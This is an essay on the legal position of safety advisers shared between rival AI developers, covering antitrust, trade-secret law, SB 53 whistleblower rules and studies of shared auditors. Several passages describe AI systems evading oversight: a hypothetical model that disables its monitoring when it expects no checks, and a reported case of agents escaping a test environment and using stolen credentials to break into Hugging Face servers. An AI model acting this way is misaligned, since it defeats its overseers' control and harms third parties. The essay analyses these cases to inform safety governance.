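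The ban applies only if each corporation has more than a set amount of capital, surplus and undivided profits. In Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026), the agency set this at $54,402,000 from January 16, 2026. Even above that size, two competitors may share a director if any of these conditions holds:

- Either company's sales in competition with the other are below $5,440,200.
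- Either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

These exceptions allow some important ties in AI. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing could share a director with OpenAI, even if they compete fiercely for researchers. A very large company can also be exempt because AI is a small part of its business. Suppose a company has total sales of $200 billion, including $3 billion from AI services that compete with a developer's. Its competing sales are 1.5% of the total, so Section 8 would allow the two companies to share a director.

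The law also allows a director who was eligible when elected to stay for up to a year after a change in either company's affairs makes the position unlawful. That is a long time in an industry where a customer can become a competitor within months.

Enforcement was rare for most of the law's history. The Justice Department brought 2,368 antitrust cases between 1899 and 2022, and only 11 concerned shared directors or officers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Directors usually resign before the department files a case. The government has been more active since, and by January 2025 it had ended or prevented such ties involving at least two dozen companies over a few years.

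### Investors with interests in rivals

Three well-known investors show how far the ban reaches. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, reported on their positions in December 2023:

- Reid Hoffman was a director of Microsoft and had co-founded Inflection AI, whose assistant competed with Microsoft's Copilot.
- Marc Andreessen was a director of Meta, and his venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, Mistral AI and Character AI.
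- John Doerr was a director of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chaired the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. It had invested in Together AI, a competitor of Google's cloud business.

Section 8 applies to "any two corporations" that compete and are large enough, with no requirement that they be publicly traded. Meyer was therefore wrong to say that these conflicts were legal because the statute covers only publicly traded companies. Regulators have applied it to private companies too. In December 2024, after scrutiny from the Justice Department, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games, a privately held maker of video games.

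A better reason why some of the ties may have been legal is that owning part of a company is different from serving as its director. Meyer didn't report that Andreessen or Doerr sat on the boards of the competing start-ups. Hoffman did sit on the board of Tome AI, which made a rival to Microsoft's PowerPoint, but Tome may have been too small for the ban to apply.

A venture capital firm can't necessarily avoid the law by sending a different partner to each board. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that a company may itself be serving as a director when its agent sits on a competitor's board. Whether someone is an agent depends on the facts of each case.

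Specialists in corporate governance disagreed about whether recusal could deal with these conflicts. Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School said boards usually rely on it. Nell Minow of the consultancy ValueEdge Advisors doubted it would be enough, because AI affects every part of these companies' strategy. Her objection is even stronger for safety advisers, who would have little to contribute if they sat out discussions of AI, whereas an investor-director could still help with pay or property. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, pointed out that companies often invite such directors because they know so much about the industry.

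Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, before Meyer's article, and is due to leave Microsoft's in December 2026, according to *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026). I found no report that Andreessen or Doerr had given up their seats.

OpenAI also began dealing with the problem by contract. Sam Altman said in a court declaration that during the October 2024 funding round, the company had warned certain investors that they would lose access to confidential information if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. OpenAI can protect itself this way without knowing whether an investor would legally count as a director.

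### Observers and advisers

The law is unsettled on when a board observer counts as a director under Section 8. Elon Musk and xAI raised the question in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. They complained that Hoffman had served on both companies' boards, and that Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took no position on these facts. But they argued that an observer may be a director "in certain circumstances", for example if a company sends an observer to a meeting that its own director couldn't lawfully attend. They also argued that a tie that the wording of Section 8 doesn't cover might still be an unfair method of competition under the Federal Trade Commission Act.

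That second argument could apply more easily to shared advisers, but it had less support. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), two Republican commissioners backed the filing as a whole but wrote that they would have left this argument out. They were not convinced that it described the law correctly.

In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because Hoffman and Templeton had both left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs raised it, so the court never reached the question about observers. Musk later won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims against the two companies, but *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) describes the claims' prospects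 as unclear.

The wording of Section 8 doesn't cover a shared adviser who isn't a director, officer or observer. Hendrycks is not known to have been any of these at xAI or Meta. Paul Christiano is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, but if he also advises another developer, only the directorship would count. His earlier position at Anthropic doesn't count either, since he was a trustee and left more than two years before joining OpenAI.

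Calling someone an "adviser" doesn't guarantee that Section 8 won't apply. The ban would apply if the boards of two competitors each made the same person an officer. It could also apply if one developer sent an adviser to represent it at a competitor's board meetings. Courts have refused to let companies avoid Section 8 by giving their agents a different title.

### An adviser as the hub of an agreement

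The Sherman Act is a greater risk for shared advisers because it applies to agreements regardless of anyone's title. Section 1 forbids separate companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can make such an agreement without meeting if an outsider deals with each of them and brings them all into a common plan. This is called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the outsider as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. Apple was the hub of a price-fixing conspiracy it organised among book publishers, and a court ruled the arrangement illegal even though Apple didn't compete with the publishers.

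Suppose a safety adviser to developers A and B believes both are about to release their models too early. The adviser asks A whether it would wait three months if B did the same. A says yes. The adviser takes the offer to B, B accepts, and the adviser tells A. The companies now have an agreement on release dates, although their executives have never spoken to each other.

If the adviser instead urges each company to wait, without discussing the other's plans, and each decides for itself, the companies have no agreement with each other. For this kind of conspiracy to be automatically unlawful, a plaintiff has to prove that the competitors agreed with each other, not just with the adviser. That agreement doesn't have to be formal, and a court may infer it if one company invites others to join a plan and they then act as if they had accepted.

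Whether an agreement is lawful also depends on what the companies agree to do. Price-fixing is unlawful *per se*, so a court condemns it without asking whether it did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining their actual effect on competition. They would probably apply this more lenient rule to an agreement to use the same test for dangerous abilities, since each developer could still set its own prices and release dates. None of the filings in Musk's case discusses safety agreements, so this is an inference from the general rules.

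An agreement to delay releases is much riskier. It keeps products from customers, and a court might see it as competitors limiting supply. Someone worried about a race to build dangerous AI might want a shared adviser because the adviser could persuade rivals to slow down together. But antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and the companies couldn't count on a good motive as a defense.

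An adviser could also create legal risk by trying to isolate a careless company. If two developers agreed through the adviser to press a supplier of computing power not to serve a third, the third could accuse them of a group boycott. Courts can treat a boycott among competitors as unlawful *per se*, and the victim's small size is no defence.

Advisers may find it hard to separate safety information from commercial information. If an adviser tells B that A's model failed its biology test and needs six more weeks of work, B learns about a safety problem but can also estimate when A will launch. A test score can also reveal how capable an unreleased model is. The adviser could greatly reduce the antitrust risk by explaining to B how to run the test without sharing A's result or schedule, though a contract with A might forbid even that.

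## What may an adviser tell one company about another?

An adviser may repeat public information and use general skills at any company, but normally needs a company's permission to share its unpublished findings, even those about danger. Under American law, the knowledge that a training method goes wrong can be a trade secret. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks to the authorities or their own managers. It doesn't protect outside advisers, and it doesn't protect anyone for warning a rival company.

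### Four kinds of knowledge

An adviser to developer A might learn how A's published safety framework works, how to design a good test for deception, that a certain training method made one of A's models deceptive, and how A cut the cost of training its latest model. Trade-secret law and the adviser's confidentiality agreement limit what the adviser may do with this knowledge. A director also owes the company a duty of loyalty.

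| What the adviser knows | Confidentiality agreement | Trade-secret law | Duty of loyalty (directors only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge: A's published framework | Usually allows sharing | Allows sharing | Allows sharing |
| General skill: how to design a test for deception | Usually allows use elsewhere | Allows use elsewhere | Allows use elsewhere |
| Confidential safety finding: a training method made a model deceptive | Usually forbids sharing | Probably forbids sharing | Generally forbids sharing |
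| Trade secret about capabilities: how A cut its training costs | Almost always forbids sharing | Forbids sharing, and theft is a crime | Generally forbids sharing |

Companies write their own confidentiality agreements, and those of the known safety advisers are not public, so trade-secret law is easier to describe. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lists three conditions for information to be a trade secret. People who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to find it out easily by proper means. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret.

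Under the same instruction, a new combination of public information can still be a trade secret even if every part is well known, so A's selection of published tests and passing scores could qualify. A's use of a particular test may also be confidential, even if the test is published.

The instruction excludes the skills, talents and abilities that employees develop at work, and the same reasoning should apply to advisers. But memorising a fact doesn't make it a skill. For example, "Test new training methods for deception before using them on a large model" is general advice, while "A's method made its model deceptive" is a fact about A. *Transforming the Pile of Junk* (Ferzacca, 2020) describes the boundary between skill and secret as one of the most heavily litigated questions in trade-secret law.

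Safety findings often fall near that boundary because many of them are about what not to do. According to Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025), an influential 1939 summary of American law required a trade secret to be in active use, which ruled out failed methods. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, changed this in 1979. Its drafters wrote in the official comments (published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property) that expensive research proving that a process won't work could be of great value to a competitor. Pritt, a lawyer at Boies Schiller Flexner, notes that California's legislative commentary contains the same wording.

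Ferzacca criticises the result because a researcher who changed jobs would have to repeat every one of a former employer's failures, spending the same time and money, to be certain of not "using" them. This would be wasteful in most industries, and in AI it could also mean building the dangerous model a second time.

A safety finding is a trade secret only if keeping it secret has economic value, but a finding that would save a rival a failed training run probably qualifies. According to the comments on the model act, information stops being a trade secret once the main people who could profit from it know it. If every leading developer had privately discovered the same problem, an adviser to several of them might be the only person who knew that it was no longer a trade secret, but the adviser's contracts would still apply.

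#### Where an adviser's duties are weaker

An adviser who has signed no confidentiality agreement may still have to keep a trade secret. The model act covers anyone who learned it "under circumstances giving rise to a duty to maintain its secrecy". A private meeting about an unreleased model could well qualify.

The rules are less clear for confidential information with no commercial value, such as a quarrel among A's staff over whether a model is safe. A director would generally have to keep quiet about it. An adviser without a contract might be free to talk, but A would probably stop inviting them.

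Advisers also have a weaker duty to speak up than directors do. Someone who sits on the boards of both A and B owes loyalty to each, so keeping A's secret could breach their duty to B. An adviser owes B only what their contract requires.

Passing on a trade secret can be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The offender must intend someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and must intend or know that the owner will be harmed. An adviser who only wanted to prevent an accident would have a good defence that they did not intend anyone to benefit economically. The company that owns the secret can sue without proving either intention.

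### A worked case

Suppose developer A tries an unpublished training method that makes its models much cheaper to train. In testing, a model trained this way switches off its monitoring software whenever it predicts that nobody will check. Developer A abandons the method. The only outsider who has seen the results is an adviser who has signed confidentiality agreements with both A and its rival, developer B.

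Two months later, B's staff tell the adviser that they have thought of the same method and in six weeks will use it on their next large model. B is free to use the method, because the model act allows independent invention. But the adviser knows about the behaviour that B is unaware of.

#### Silence

Saying nothing is legally safest for the adviser, unless the contract with B requires a warning. The risk then falls on B and on anyone its model harms. If B's usual tests have a 60% chance of catching the behaviour (an invented figure), B has a 40% chance of missing it when the adviser stays silent.

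Many safety advisers would find silence hard to accept. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Silence may also be hard to keep up. If B's staff ask what the adviser thinks of the plan, the adviser would be lying to say "I have no concerns" and would hint at a problem by declining to answer.

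#### A general warning

The adviser could tell B to check whether any model trained by a new method tampers with its monitoring. This is general advice that any competent specialist might give. If the check raises the chance of catching the behaviour to 90%, and there is a 50% chance that B runs it, the risk of missing the behaviour falls from 40% to 25%.

However, the timing of a warning can reveal A's secret. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that another developer has had trouble with the method. B also knows that this adviser always raises the subject after seeing trouble elsewhere, and one time in five otherwise. The warning multiplies the odds by five, from 1:9 to 5:9, so B should now put the chance at about 36%.

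An adviser who gives every company the same warning about every new method reveals nothing about A by warning B. The warning is still useful because B can find the problem by running the check, even though it gives B no special reason to worry. The adviser needs to have started giving these warnings before learning of A's result, since starting afterwards would also be a hint.

A more pointed hint could expose B to a lawsuit. The model act also covers a company that uses a secret when it has reason to know that the secret came through someone with a duty to keep it. B's lawyers might therefore prefer that B not hear the hint. If A won, a court could hardly order B to stop using the finding, since that would mean going ahead with the dangerous method. It might instead make B pay the development costs it had saved. The comments on the act cite an earlier case involving IBM in which a court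 imposed liability for such savings.

#### Asking A for permission

The adviser can tell B anything A consents to share. A's consent removes both the contractual problem and the trade-secret problem. A has some reason to agree, because an accident at B could bring stricter rules for the whole industry. A also has reasons to refuse, because agreeing would save a rival from an expensive mistake and mean admitting that A's own model had misbehaved.

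If the adviser asks A for permission to warn B about this method, A learns what B is planning. The adviser therefore has to ask for something broader, such as permission to tell all other developers, without explaining why the matter has become urgent. A may then see no reason to hurry, even though B will start in six weeks.

Asking would have been much easier two months earlier, when A had just found the problem and the adviser knew nothing of B's plans. It would have been better still if A's contract with the adviser had allowed the adviser to share certain safety findings from the start. Ferzacca proposes a similar arrangement for whole industries, in which competitors sign a contract to exchange information about their failures through a central body. That body would guard against members who took information without contributing any or misused what they received. This suits safety findings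 well, although the companies would have to keep the exchange within antitrust limits. They would also have to trust each other to report embarrassing failures, which is hard to check through a contract.

#### Reporting to an authority

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public as well as from developers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Our adviser could use this channel, but the result at A may not qualify. The definition includes a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but not if the behaviour appears in a test designed to bring it out.

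If the model had switched off its monitoring during ordinary work inside A, the company might well have had to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. A large developer that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

This difference also affects the adviser's legal position. The U.S. Code gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The adviser can therefore report a suspected violation if A missed the deadline, but the immunity doesn't apply if A broke no law, however dangerous the method is. The provision doesn't address claims for breach of contract.

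SB 53's whistleblower rules go further because they protect reports of a "specific and substantial danger" even when nobody has broken the law. But they cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must meet the law's definition of catastrophic. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that contractors, board members and outside evaluators get no protection. It suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but a shared adviser would have trouble making that argument because they work for more than one.

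| Person | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Reports a suspected violation of law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a frontier developer responsible for critical safety risks | SB 53 bars retaliation | California law bars retaliation; federal immunity from trade-secret claims |
| Other employee | No protection under SB 53 | California law bars retaliation; federal immunity from trade-secret claims |
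| Adviser, contractor, outside director or evaluator | No protection under SB 53 | Federal immunity from trade-secret claims only |

Even employees covered by the whistleblower protections may not find them very reassuring. LawAI points out that the fine for violating them is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, although an employee can also sue for damages. A company can punish an adviser more easily, by no longer asking for their advice.

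A report would also do little to stop B in time. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the emergency office's yearly summary leaves out names. Officials may pass reports to the governor, legislators, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention competitors. LawAI adds that the office has no clear power to make a company change what it does. The adviser might do better to approach a federal body that tests models, since its staff could look for the behaviour if B submitted its model for evaluation.

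#### Resignation

An adviser who leaves A still isn't free to talk, because the duty to keep a trade secret depends on how they learned it. They could leave B instead, which would end their awkward position, but B would lose someone who could have argued for better testing. B might take a sudden resignation as a warning about its plan, or it might assume the adviser was busy.

A public resignation would attract more attention, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even about imminent danger. The adviser would have to either stay vague or reveal A's finding and risk a lawsuit.

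An adviser who believed that many people could die might decide to tell B everything anyway. That could be the right decision, but none of the laws above would protect the adviser. Otherwise, the best plan is probably to insist on the monitoring check at B while asking A for permission to warn every developer. If A refuses and seems to have broken a reporting rule, the adviser could consult a lawyer about informing the authorities.

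### The firings at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026, which shows that sharing safety information can be risky when the rules are in dispute. None of them was a shared adviser, but two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, did the kind of work that an adviser to several companies might do.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that the company had asked to audit a serious incident. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

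Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which includes being able to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang, the third employee, said OpenAI's stated reason concerned her access to an executive's email.

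OpenAI said instead that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished legitimate safety work or a real breach.

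The two sides disagree even about whether clear rules existed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and they asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An adviser with roles at several companies needs such rules at each one. SB 53 wouldn't settle the matter, because it names public authorities and people inside the company as recipients, and METR is neither.

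The letter also describes the damage a leak can do. On September 1, The Information reported on a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which raised concerns about how well anyone could monitor it. The three denied being the source and said the article had undermined their attempts to agree limits with other companies. An adviser who breaks a confidence to prevent one danger may make later dangers harder to prevent, because companies that fear leaks have less reason to talk to each other.

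### Do the usual safeguards work?

Companies usually manage an adviser's divided loyalties through disclosure, limits on pay, recusal and barriers between teams. Each measure deals with part of the problem, and the more effective measures tend to reduce what the adviser can contribute.

If an adviser tells company A that they also work with company B, A can decide what to show them, but that doesn't settle what the adviser may repeat. A may show the adviser very little, which protects its secrets but also keeps the adviser from spotting problems. Disclosing the tie publicly also helps people judge the adviser's statements about each company. Hendrycks's published profiles, for example, left out his role at Meta, so readers could easily miss it.

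#### Nominal pay

Hendrycks's token pay gave him little financial reason to favour xAI or Scale AI, and he would have lost only $13 a year by leaving both. This gave him an advantage over an adviser whose income or shares depend on staying.

Money is only one reason to go easy on a company. Advisers may feel too loyal to embarrass people who trusted them with sensitive work, even if their salary is $1. They also need continued access, which a company can withdraw at any time. An adviser who believes they are preventing a disaster may care far more about keeping that access than about a fee.

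Advisers also have a reputational motive to play down a company's bad results, because its failures reflect badly on them once they have publicly joined it. In the case above, an unpaid adviser would fear losing access to A as much as a highly paid one would, and would have the same duty to keep A's secrets.

#### Recusal

Christiano still advises CAISI, a government body, but is recused from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there, which shows how much advice this safeguard can rule out. The ban on evaluations is much broader than the one on OpenAI matters, because it covers the models of Google, Anthropic and every other developer.

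There are good reasons for it. If he evaluated a rival's model, he could learn its weaknesses while helping to oversee OpenAI, and the rival might reasonably question whether his evaluation was fair. But the government loses his help with one of the subjects he knows best, even though he remains its adviser.

He can still advise CAISI on other matters that don't involve OpenAI, such as how to reduce risks that tests have found. A narrower recusal, covering only OpenAI's models, would have let CAISI use more of his expertise. But it would also have required OpenAI's competitors to let one of OpenAI's overseers examine their unreleased models, and they might have refused.

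Recusal also cannot remove what Christiano already knows. Before September 2026 he may have seen unpublished weaknesses in several developers' models, and some of that knowledge could be relevant when OpenAI's safety committee discusses OpenAI's own models. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment mentions no recusal at OpenAI. A conflict could also arise over METR, which began inside the nonprofit he founded. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to his committee, among others, and asked OpenAI to keep working with METR. It is not public whether he takes part in decisions about METR's access.

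#### Barriers between teams

An organisation with several staff can assign different people to rival companies and stop them from sharing notes, as METR does with unreleased models. An adviser who works alone can't do this, because they hear both companies' secrets.

A company can set up the barrier itself by discussing safety procedures with the adviser but withholding training methods and launch dates. In the worked case, the adviser would then never have learned about A's result and would have faced no dilemma, but B would have been no safer. A barrier protects companies from leaks much better than it protects the public from a mistake that one of them has already made.

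### Scale AI after Meta's investment

How Scale AI's customers reacted to Meta's investment in June 2025 gives some idea of how much developers value secrecy from a shared supplier. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta was buying 49% of the data company in a deal that valued it at more than $29 billion. Other reports put the price at $14.3 billion.

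Scale labelled data for most of Meta's main competitors, including Google and OpenAI. Meta's stake in Scale carried no votes, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* noted concerns that the deal might still let Meta learn about its rivals' AI development. Alexandr Wang, who left Scale for Meta as part of the deal, presumably knew a lot about what Scale's customers had ordered.

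Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Within days of Meta's deal with Scale, Google intended to cut ties, according to a Reuters report cited in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly looking to distance themselves from Scale, according to *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, June 16, 2025).

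Nolan's article was mainly about OpenAI, whose finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said the company would stay with Scale. Three days later, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was leaving. OpenAI said it had begun to wind down the work before Meta's investment, according to *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025). If so, its departure is weak evidence about secrecy. Scale had also supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, so leaving was probably easy.

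Google's reaction is better evidence because Google was one of Scale's largest customers and moved quickly. But the $200 million doesn't measure how much Google valued secrecy, because Google could spend that money at another data company. Google may also have disliked supporting a business half-owned by a competitor, or doubted that Scale would do as well without Wang.

xAI's case bears most directly on shared advisers. Hendrycks was probably still advising both xAI and Scale in June 2025, and there is no sign that xAI objected to his double role. Yet it reportedly wanted distance from Scale once Meta owned part of it. A data company handles a developer's actual training material every day, while an adviser sees only what the developer chooses to show, so xAI may have had less to fear from Hendrycks. Developers that worry about a rival's non-voting stake in a supplier would probably be just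 as careful about what they show an adviser whom they share with that rival.

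## How do shared auditors and evaluators compare with shared advisers?

Auditors and evaluators can probably spread a practice more reliably than advisers can, because they apply the same written method to every client. Studies of financial auditors give this some support, finding that companies that use the same large audit firm have slightly more similar accounts. But auditors seem to leak information occasionally, and competitors are wary of sharing an auditor. The outside organizations that test AI models work under looser rules than financial auditors, and AI companies are about to need many more of them.

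### How one audit firm serves rivals

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules and publishes an opinion. *The Audit Industry* (Ascher, 2008) reports that four firms (PricewaterhouseCoopers, KPMG, Ernst & Young and Deloitte) audit nearly all global public companies. Competitors therefore often share an auditor.

Auditors talk to senior executives, sit in on meetings of the board's audit committee and read board minutes, so they probably see more than most safety advisers do. The American profession's code of conduct forbids them to disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent, but they can still use the general knowledge they pick up at one client when they work for another.

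In American public companies, the audit committee must engage the auditor, and the board and shareholders usually ratify the choice, as Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains. Executives therefore don't choose the auditor alone, whereas an AI developer can appoint or drop a safety adviser without any such procedure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

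The duty of confidentiality covers well-meant warnings too. In the 1970s the accounting firm Alexander Grant learned that one client, a payroll company called Consolidata, was in financial trouble. The firm warned other clients who used Consolidata's services, and Consolidata sued and won. A safety adviser who wants to warn one developer about a danger seen at another is in much the same position.

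### Similar accounts

*Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) compared accruals in 2.47 million pairs of American companies from 1987 to 2011, with each pair drawn from the same industry and year. Accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on estimates and timing instead of cash, such as an allowance for customers who may not pay. They differed less when the two companies had the same Big 4 auditor than when they had different Big 4 auditors, by about 0.1% of total assets.

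Similar companies may choose the same auditor, so Francis and colleagues followed pairs in which one company switched to the other's auditor. The gap between them then shrank by roughly 0.4% of assets. The median company in the sample made an operating profit of 7.33% of its assets, so a change of that size would raise or lower its profit by about 5.5%.

They found no effect on cash flows, which an auditor's judgement can't change, or on unusual one-off items, which a standard procedure is unlikely to cover. This suggests the similarity comes from each audit firm's own rules for applying the accounting standards. All four firms have written guides to their rules, which clients can also buy. Deloitte charged $2,000 for a subscription.

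Clients sometimes copy their auditor's wording. Francis and colleagues cite research on companies that told investors not to rely on certain figures that accounting rules made them publish. Clients of Ernst & Young were four times as likely to say this as clients of other national audit firms, and they used the example statement in Ernst & Young's guidance almost verbatim. If an AI evaluator published an example safety policy, developers could easily copy its wording into their own frameworks, whether or not they changed how they worked.

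The evidence for smaller audit firms was weak and inconsistent, perhaps because they can't afford such detailed rules. But a lone adviser might still have an effect, because individual auditors seem to matter too. Chinese audit reports name the people who sign them, and *How a Shared Auditor Affects Firm-Pair Comparability* found that two companies with the same signing auditor had more comparable accounts, even after allowing for the influence of the audit firm.

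When two companies stopped sharing an auditor, their accounts didn't become measurably less alike, and Francis and colleagues don't explain why. Companies may keep habits they have already learned, in which case a practice can continue after the person who introduced it leaves. Or something else about companies that switch auditors may have produced part of the original effect.

They also warn that consistent accounts aren't necessarily better, because a uniform rule can make different situations look the same. An auditor who uses the same method for every client will tend to miss the same errors at each one.

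### Leaks in takeovers

Takeovers are a good place to look for leaks, since the buyer would want to know what the target's auditor knows. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2014) examined deals between public companies from 1985 to 2010. In about 26% of the deals between clients of the largest audit firms, the buyer and the target had the same auditor. That figure alone doesn't mean much, because four equally large firms would produce 25% by chance, although there were more than four large firms for most of the period.

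The prices are more informative. Buyers normally pay more than a target's market value, and this premium averaged 45.8%. It was about 4.2 percentage points lower when the two companies shared an auditor, which saved the buyer about $36 million on an average deal. The effect nearly doubled when the same local office audited both companies, and it was concentrated among small targets. A large buyer will probably keep paying audit fees after the deal, so the auditor has more reason to please it than a small company that is about to be acquired.

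Dhaliwal and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with auditors breaking the confidentiality rule, mainly through talk within an office, though nobody observed such a conversation. In *Common auditors in M&A transactions*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2016) see shared auditors more favourably, as intermediaries who reduce uncertainty and lead to better acquisitions. Both groups found a stronger effect within a single office. The discount is less certain, because an earlier version of the 2016 study found no significant link between shared auditors and the premium.

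The overall effect was weaker after Sarbanes-Oxley but persisted among companies that shared an office. AI evaluators could face a similar temptation if they depend on a few very large developers for work and also test models for start-ups.

### Rivals that avoid each other's auditor

Companies often act as if leaks are a real risk. The 1989 merger that formed Ernst & Young left the new firm auditing both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. It soon gave up PepsiCo, apparently because Coca-Cola asked it to. Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, later told the body that oversees American auditors that companies rule out audit firms for reasons including their work for a main competitor, a possible hostile bidder or a company developing a rival technology.

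*Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, a UCLA dissertation, studied shared auditors using mergers between large audit firms and the collapse of another, Arthur Andersen, in 2002. These events changed who audited whom without individual clients choosing it. The dissertation found that rivals, particularly secretive manufacturers, were reluctant to use the same auditor, and that companies with the same auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising. Because Andersen's collapse abruptly ended some of these shared relationships, it gives better evidence of cause than a simple comparison would.

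Their worry may be justified. Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, found that companies' operating performance improved after they switched to an auditor with knowledge of a competitor. It improved because they cut costs, not because they sold more, which suggests that the auditor brought useful information about how the competitor ran its business.

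Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2020), in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that competitors were less likely to share an audit partner, the individual in charge of an audit, when they thought information leaks would be harmful. This concern didn't stop them from sharing an audit office. Where companies weren't worried about leaks, sharing a partner could bring lower fees and fewer accounting errors.

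Zhao (2021) reached a compatible result by studying American states that adopted a doctrine making it harder for employees who know trade secrets to join a rival. On average, competitors in those states were no less likely to share an audit office than before, although the doctrine might have been expected to make them worry more about secrets leaking in other ways, such as through auditors.

This is slightly odd, because the takeover studies suggest that information leaks within offices. Clients may underestimate the risk, or news of a possible deal may leak more easily than product secrets. Either way, AI developers might be willing to use the same evaluation organisation as a rival if different people did the work. But developers with the same adviser share a person, which companies in Kang and colleagues' study tried to avoid.

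### Help with public knowledge

Some of the useful information that outsiders have is public, such as the contents of patents. Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026), in *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, followed 162,483 pairs of American public companies from 2000 to 2018 and found that pairs with the same local audit office cited each other's patents 6.6% more often than comparable pairs.

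When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, and some companies ended up sharing an audit office by accident. Citations between these newly connected companies rose by 6.0% relative to pairs that still used different offices. The rise came only after the new auditors had spent some time with their clients. That delay is hard to explain if similar companies were simply choosing the same auditor.

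Tian and colleagues suggest that auditors help clients judge which public inventions are worth building on. The effect was stronger for recent patents, whose commercial value is hard to assess, and reached 8.6% when both companies were innovation-intensive. However, the researchers couldn't observe what auditors told anyone, and an auditor may have little technical expertise.

This is probably the best financial parallel to a safety adviser's judgement of rivals' published practices, and an adviser with technical knowledge should be better able than an accountant to make that judgement. However, the citation effect was also concentrated within local offices, where takeover information seemed to leak, so the useful advice and the leaks may come from the same conversations.

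### Who evaluates AI models, and on what terms

Evaluators of AI models don't yet have a common set of rules. The table gives examples of their work. "Unknown" means no reliable public account has turned up.

| Evaluator | Example of models tested | Who pays | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Donors; developers give free access to models but no money | Voluntary access; METR publishes its own reports |
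| Apollo Research | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Unknown | Voluntary access before release; Anthropic published the main findings |
| Gray Swan AI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and competing models | Commercial customers; individual contracts unknown | Anthropic published results from a test that Gray Swan ran |
| US government institute, now CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | Taxpayers | Voluntary access before release; public reports |
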